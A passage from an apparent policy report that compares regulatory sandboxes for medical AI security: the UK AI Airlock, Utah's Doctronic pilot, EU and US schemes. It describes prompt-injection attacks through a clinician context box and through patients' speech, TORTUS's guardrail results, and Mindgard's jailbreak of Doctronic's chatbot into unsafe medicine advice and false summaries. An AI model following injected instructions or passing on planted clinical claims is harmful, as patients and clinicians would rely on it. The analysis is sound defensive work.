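Some sandboxes, such as Utah's, suspend a rule for the participant, while others leave the rules in force and provide advice, expert workshops or a protected place to test. Companies join to learn how the regulator will treat a new kind of product, and the regulator learns where its rules don't fit.

A useful sandbox for medical AI security would bring in attackers from outside the company, because developers' own tests tend to make their defences look stronger than they are. It would also share the results with other companies, and protect patients' data throughout. Schemes designed for other purposes can reasonably miss some of these criteria, but the criteria help in judging how much those schemes can contribute to the rules above.

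### The British AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started the AI Airlock, its first sandbox for medical AI, in spring 2024. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), 40 companies and teams applied to the pilot, five went forward and four finished. Testing took place in three settings. In workshops, regulators, clinicians, lawyers and engineers worked through scenarios. In virtual tests, the software ran on a computer with prepared inputs. In real-world tests, it ran alongside normal care on anonymised patient data, and doctors did not use its answers.

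None of the four pilot projects studied attacks, but two bear on security. AutoMedica asked its guideline assistant 436 medical questions. The version that looked up answers in official British guidelines produced no hallucinations, while a baseline model produced 23. The questions tested for ordinary errors, not for the effects of planted documents. Newton's Tree monitored an AI product at two hospitals, reviewed 180 reports, and found that staff at one site relied on it too heavily, partly because of tiredness, time pressure and inexperience. Clinicians who rely on a product this way are unlikely to catch a manipulated answer.

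Phase 2 of the AI Airlock sandbox accepted seven of 51 applicants. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) shows that four, including an app for genetic eye disease and a tool for triaging skin lesions, took part only in workshops. The other three also ran software tests: PANProfiler, which reads tissue slides for bowel cancer; Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries; and TORTUS, a note-taking product. Of these, only TORTUS's published tests included a defence against prompt injection.

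### TORTUS: two safety controls in two settings

TORTUS listens to a consultation, transcribes it, and uses a language model to write the clinical note or referral letter. Clinicians can also type extra information into a context box, and they must review the draft before it enters the patient's record. The company self-certified the product as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class in Britain, on the grounds that it only documents care. If the notes began to suggest diagnoses or treatments, the product might belong in a higher class with outside scrutiny.

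The company tested two controls. The Context Guardrail screens what a user types into the context box and is meant to stop prompt injections and requests outside the product's purpose, such as asking for a treatment plan. The Shell compares each statement in the finished draft with the transcript and the context box, then removes or rewrites anything that neither supports.

To measure how often notes went beyond the product's purpose, TORTUS split each note into short passages and picked out those that the consultation did not support. It then used another language model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether each of these passages would lead to a diagnosis being made or changed, would lead to a change in medication, or could affect clinical decisions in any other way. If any passage met any of these criteria, the whole note counted as out of scope. One flagged note included an AI-generated claim that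 the patient had never been exposed to asbestos, which nobody had said. A doctor who believed it might rule out an occupational lung disease.

The virtual test used simulated consultations from public collections. The company wrote its own text for the context box and inserted some into every consultation. Some of this text was an open request for a diagnosis and treatment plan, and some read like an ordinary remark about the patient's vitamins. The real-world test ran copies of live consultations through four versions of the system, with each control on or off. It ran in the background without affecting patients or clinicians, and the company neither stored nor saw the text.

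MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), in which TORTUS wrote its own chapter, gives these results.

| Measure | Both off | Guardrail only | Shell only | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated notes with out-of-scope content | 56% | 42% | 13% | 10% |
| Real notes with out-of-scope content | 39% | 30% | 17% | 20% |
| Average share of a real note that was out of scope | 2.9% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

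The programme report says that the Context Guardrail had no significant effect in real use, but also that out-of-scope content fell from about 39% of real notes to 20% "with guardrails active". The report's table shows that the 20% comes from the version with both controls on, and that the Shell alone did slightly better, at 17%. The drop therefore came from the Shell, which checks for invented content whether or not anyone is attacking. In the company's statistical model, which allowed for differences between consultations, the Shell had a clear effect (p < 0.001) and the guardrail did not (p = 0.36).

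The 30% for the guardrail alone still looks like an improvement, but it is probably a misprint. For a yes-or-no measure, the standard deviation follows from the percentage:

standard deviation = √(share × (1 − share))

This calculation gives 0.46 for a share of 30%, but the company's table lists 0.49, which fits a share of about 40%. The table's other three real-world rows are consistent with the calculation. The average share of out-of-scope text also barely moved, from 2.9% to 2.8%. The guardrail acts on text in the context box, which clinicians had left empty in about 85% of consultations, so it had little opportunity to change nine notes in every hundred.

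The guardrail made no measurable difference in real use because there was little for it to stop. TORTUS concludes that its users rarely try to manipulate the system. MHRA concludes more broadly that companies which rely on adversarial tests may prepare for conditions that seldom occur and miss the variety of normal use. That is a fair warning about accuracy, but a security defence against a rare attack will always look useless in a sample of ordinary users, even if it works.

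The out-of-scope analysis also covered only 580 real consultations, a small sample for this purpose. If one consultation in 1,000 contained an attack, a sample of this size would have a 56% chance (0.999⁵⁸⁰) of containing none. TORTUS processed at least 53,681 consultations in a single week, and at the same rate about 54 of those would contain an attack.

A larger gap in the test's design is that the Shell accepts the transcript and the context box as evidence. If somebody typed a false test result into the box, or a patient stated one aloud, the Shell would treat a note that repeated it as well supported. The out-of-scope measure would probably miss it too, because it examines only unsupported passages. Sakib and colleagues' defence has a similar weakness against planted findings. The guardrail might catch a typed instruction, but according to its description it does not screen what patients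 say. The simulated attacks all went through the context box.

TORTUS took the inserted attack texts from its own red-team exercise, ran the tests and analysed the results. A language model judged the notes. The MHRA's pilot had already warned that using one language model to check another can reinforce shared errors, and Safe Summarisation found in phase 2 that such a judge is not enough on its own. The judge's totals contain at least one error. With both controls on, the report puts 12% of simulated notes in the category "other" clinical decisions, though only 10% of notes had out-of-scope content of any kind.

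The case does well on the other two parts of the test. The results are public, including the unflattering ones, so rivals can learn that a check for invented content matters more in daily use than an input filter. The company protected patients' records by never keeping them, but this means nobody can go back to the flagged notes to see whether the judge was right.

### Updates and safety filters in the other British cases

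A model may need a fix within days of a successful attack, and a regulator has to decide whether the fixed model counts as a new product. A predetermined change control plan settles this in advance by describing the updates the company expects to make, the tests each one must pass and the results that would block it. The Safe Summarisation team drew up such a plan for changes to its prompts and for a switch to a newer language model. NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* says that the team used only synthetic data, not patient data.

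The plan ties each update to measures such as the hallucination rate and the completeness of the summary. MHRA's detailed list of these measures does not include an attack success rate. A newer model could therefore pass every check while following hidden instructions that the old one ignored. Adding a set of prompt injections to the checks would take little work, but the company would need to keep changing the set, or the model might pass only because its developers had trained it on those examples.

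Draft British regulations from 2026 would give these plans a legal basis, but only for products that an outside body must approve. This would exclude Class I products like TORTUS. The MHRA reports that nobody checks the company's statement of purpose for a Class I product before the product enters the market.

Numan, a digital health company, has a weight-loss chatbot called Nu and a companion program called Aegis that reviews Nu's conversations afterwards for unsafe messages. Numan wanted to know whether the law would treat Aegis differently if it blocked unsafe messages as they were written. If a live safety filter could turn a wellness app into a regulated device, companies would have a reason to leave the filter out. The MHRA explored the boundary between wellness apps and regulated devices in its workshops but did not settle where it lies.

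### Prescription renewals in Utah

Under a 2024 law, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree not to enforce particular state requirements against a company in its sandbox for a limited period. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic illnesses. Ordinarily only a licensed clinician may do that. The state can't suspend federal law, so the FDA's powers and any duties under HIPAA remain.

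A patient who wants a renewal answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The system checks the prescription history and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. It may renew about 190 common drugs, but it cannot renew controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants for attention disorders, or start a new treatment. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may act alone in that class.

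The drug list is a fixed rule outside the model, so persuading the chatbot that a patient needs an opioid should not produce a prescription for one. For drugs on the list, some protection depends on what the patient says. Someone who hides a new pregnancy or a kidney problem could obtain a drug that has become dangerous for them, though a patient could deceive a busy doctor in the same way. An attacker who controlled the patient's records or messages would be harder for the chatbot or a doctor to notice.

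The review of 250 cases is a reasonable check for common errors. If the system made a dangerous mistake in 1% of renewals, reviewers would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one, but if it made one in every 1,000 renewals, the chance would be only 22%. The sample consists of ordinary patients, as in the TORTUS test, so even a perfect result would be little evidence that the system resists deliberate manipulation. Doctronic also advertised that its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but that company figure predates the pilot and concerns a different task.

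Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI, attacked Doctronic's public chatbot outside the sandbox and published the results in March 2026. Its researchers got the chatbot to ignore its instructions and give unsafe advice about medicines and vaccines. They also reported that false information could carry over into the summary the chatbot prepares for a clinician. That would be more serious than a bad answer to the patient, because the clinician might rely on the summary without having seen the conversation.

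Doctronic replied that the renewal service in Utah has safeguards the public chatbot lacks, including the restricted list of drugs, and that it excludes controlled substances whatever the chatbot writes. The reply is reasonable, since Mindgard did not test the sandbox version or show that anyone could obtain a prescription. However, Doctronic has not published the results of an outside attack on the Utah version, so the public cannot check how strong the extra safeguards are. Mindgard also sells the kind of testing that its findings suggest is needed, which gives it a commercial interest in the findings but does not make them wrong.

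In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it began and that it put patients at risk. The state does not seem to have suspended it. State law limits such agreements to twelve months, with one possible extension, so Utah will have to decide whether the results justify another year.

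Utah could have used the scheme to require the attack testing that Mindgard did on its own, but with the company's cooperation and on the version that patients use. An authorised team could have worked on a copy of the service with invented patients and no connection to a pharmacy. The agreement instead relied on medical review, which is suited to catching honest mistakes rather than attacks. Other companies learned about the chatbot's weakness from Mindgard's publication and the press, not from the sandbox. Patient data had only the ordinary protection of a medical service, because the pilot treats real patients and must use their records.

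### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. A company agrees on a plan with the national authority, then develops or tests its system under supervision. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined for breaking the Act during the test, but it remains liable for any harm it causes. The authority can stop the test if a serious risk to health or rights appears and the company can't reduce it.

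Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, under strict conditions. Health care qualifies because the Act lists the detection, diagnosis and treatment of disease among the permitted public interests.

- The company must show that anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data would not do the job.
- The data must stay in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can enter.
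- The processing must not lead to decisions about the people in the data.
- Personal data that the test creates must not leave the sandbox, and the company must delete all the personal data at the end.
- The company must document the training and testing, and publish a short summary of the project.

The condition on non-personal data could be an obstacle for a company that wants to test a pneumothorax model against evasion attacks, because the company could use public chest X-rays instead. A privacy audit has a much stronger case for using personal data. To find out whether a model reveals who was in its training data, an auditor needs the real training records, not synthetic ones. An approved sandbox could therefore let outside researchers lawfully run the kind of patient-by-patient audit that Knolle and colleagues carried out on research data.

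The rule on data created in the sandbox makes it hard to share evidence. If a tester alters a real patient's scan and the model then misses the disease, the altered scan is probably personal data created in the sandbox, which the tester could not send to another vendor. The duty to delete the data also means that nobody could repeat the original test later. Both rules protect patients, and a sandbox could plan for them by recording the attack method and the failure rates before the data is deleted.

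The Act is weaker on making results public. When a company finishes in a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can show to the body that assesses its product. The European Commission and the board of national authorities may read the report, but the public may read it only if both the company and the authority agree. A company whose model failed badly has little reason to agree. The authorities must also publish annual reports, which should at least include general lessons. The Act does not require a sandbox to invite outside attackers, though national authorities could make that part of a plan.

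Spain set up a pilot before the deadline, under a 2023 decree. It admitted 12 high-risk systems in 2025 and then published a series of practical guides, including one on cybersecurity. The guides help companies that never took part, but they don't show how particular products performed. Other countries are at earlier stages, and the results so far are more useful for organising paperwork than for understanding how medical models behave under attack.

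### Sandboxes run by data-protection regulators

Data-protection authorities started running sandboxes earlier, and several of their cases come from hospitals. The authority helps a project work out how to comply with privacy law, which still applies in the sandbox, and usually publishes its conclusions.

Norway's data-protection authority worked with Helse Bergen on a tool to predict which patients are likely to return to hospital soon after discharge. It also advised Akershus University Hospital on a model to detect signs of heart failure in electrocardiograms. That project dealt largely with fairness, including the risk that the model would work less well for some ethnic groups. France's authority chose digital health as the theme of its first sandbox, in 2021. One participant, Lille University Hospital, wanted to use federated learning to train models across several hospitals' data stores.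 Britain's Information Commissioner took on an NHS project to record patients' consent to the use of their data in research. The Commissioner also sits on the Airlock's committee of experts.

These cases meet two parts of the test, because other hospitals can read the published conclusions and the scheme's purpose is to protect personal data. But the published work is mainly legal analysis. A regulator that advises on federated learning can say who is responsible for the model updates and which contracts the hospitals need, but only an experiment can show whether somebody can rebuild an X-ray from an update. The Lille project would have been a natural place to try a gradient inversion attack on synthetic images and publish the result.

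A joint scheme could correct this. The data-protection authority would decide what an auditor may do with patient records, and the device regulator would decide how much robustness a diagnostic product needs. Neither regulator can choose the right privacy budget alone, because noise that protects patients' privacy can also lower accuracy.

### The proposed US SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, but it has not become law. It would let AI companies ask the White House science office for a waiver from federal regulations that hinder a product. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. Applicants would have to explain the risks to health, safety and consumers and how they would reduce them. They would also have to report serious incidents quickly, and they would remain liable for harm.

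Unlike Utah's agreement, the bill's waivers could in principle cover FDA and HIPAA regulations, including some that protect patient data. The bill asks companies to identify risks but does not require anyone outside the company to look for them. A vendor could describe prompt injection as a risk, promise a filter, and receive its waiver without anyone testing the filter. The White House would report to Congress on the waived rules and reported incidents, but other companies could not learn from those reports which defences had failed. The relevant agency would still have a say in each application, so the FDA could press for a red-team test before it agreed.

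### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Attackers from outside the company? | Results shared with other companies? | Patient data protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock, Britain | No | Yes, in detailed public reports | Yes, with synthetic data or text that nobody stored |
| Doctronic pilot, Utah | Not in the scheme; Mindgard tested the public chatbot on its own | Little from the sandbox itself | By ordinary law only, since real patients use it |
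| EU AI Act sandboxes | Not required | General lessons; full reports only by agreement | Yes, under strict conditions |
| Data-protection sandboxes | No | Yes, mostly legal conclusions | Yes |
| SANDBOX Act, proposed | Not required | Reports to Congress | Could be weakened by a waiver |

The Airlock has the best chance of filling the empty first column soon. The MHRA announced phase 3 on its *AI Airlock* web page on 6 October 2026. This phase has several years of government funding and focuses on monitoring products after they reach the market. It accepts academics and developers of related tools as well as device makers, so a university security group could apply. The group could plant the same hidden instructions in synthetic consultations and run them through several companies' note-taking products. The MHRA could then publish how often each product failed, and the test would use no patient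 records.
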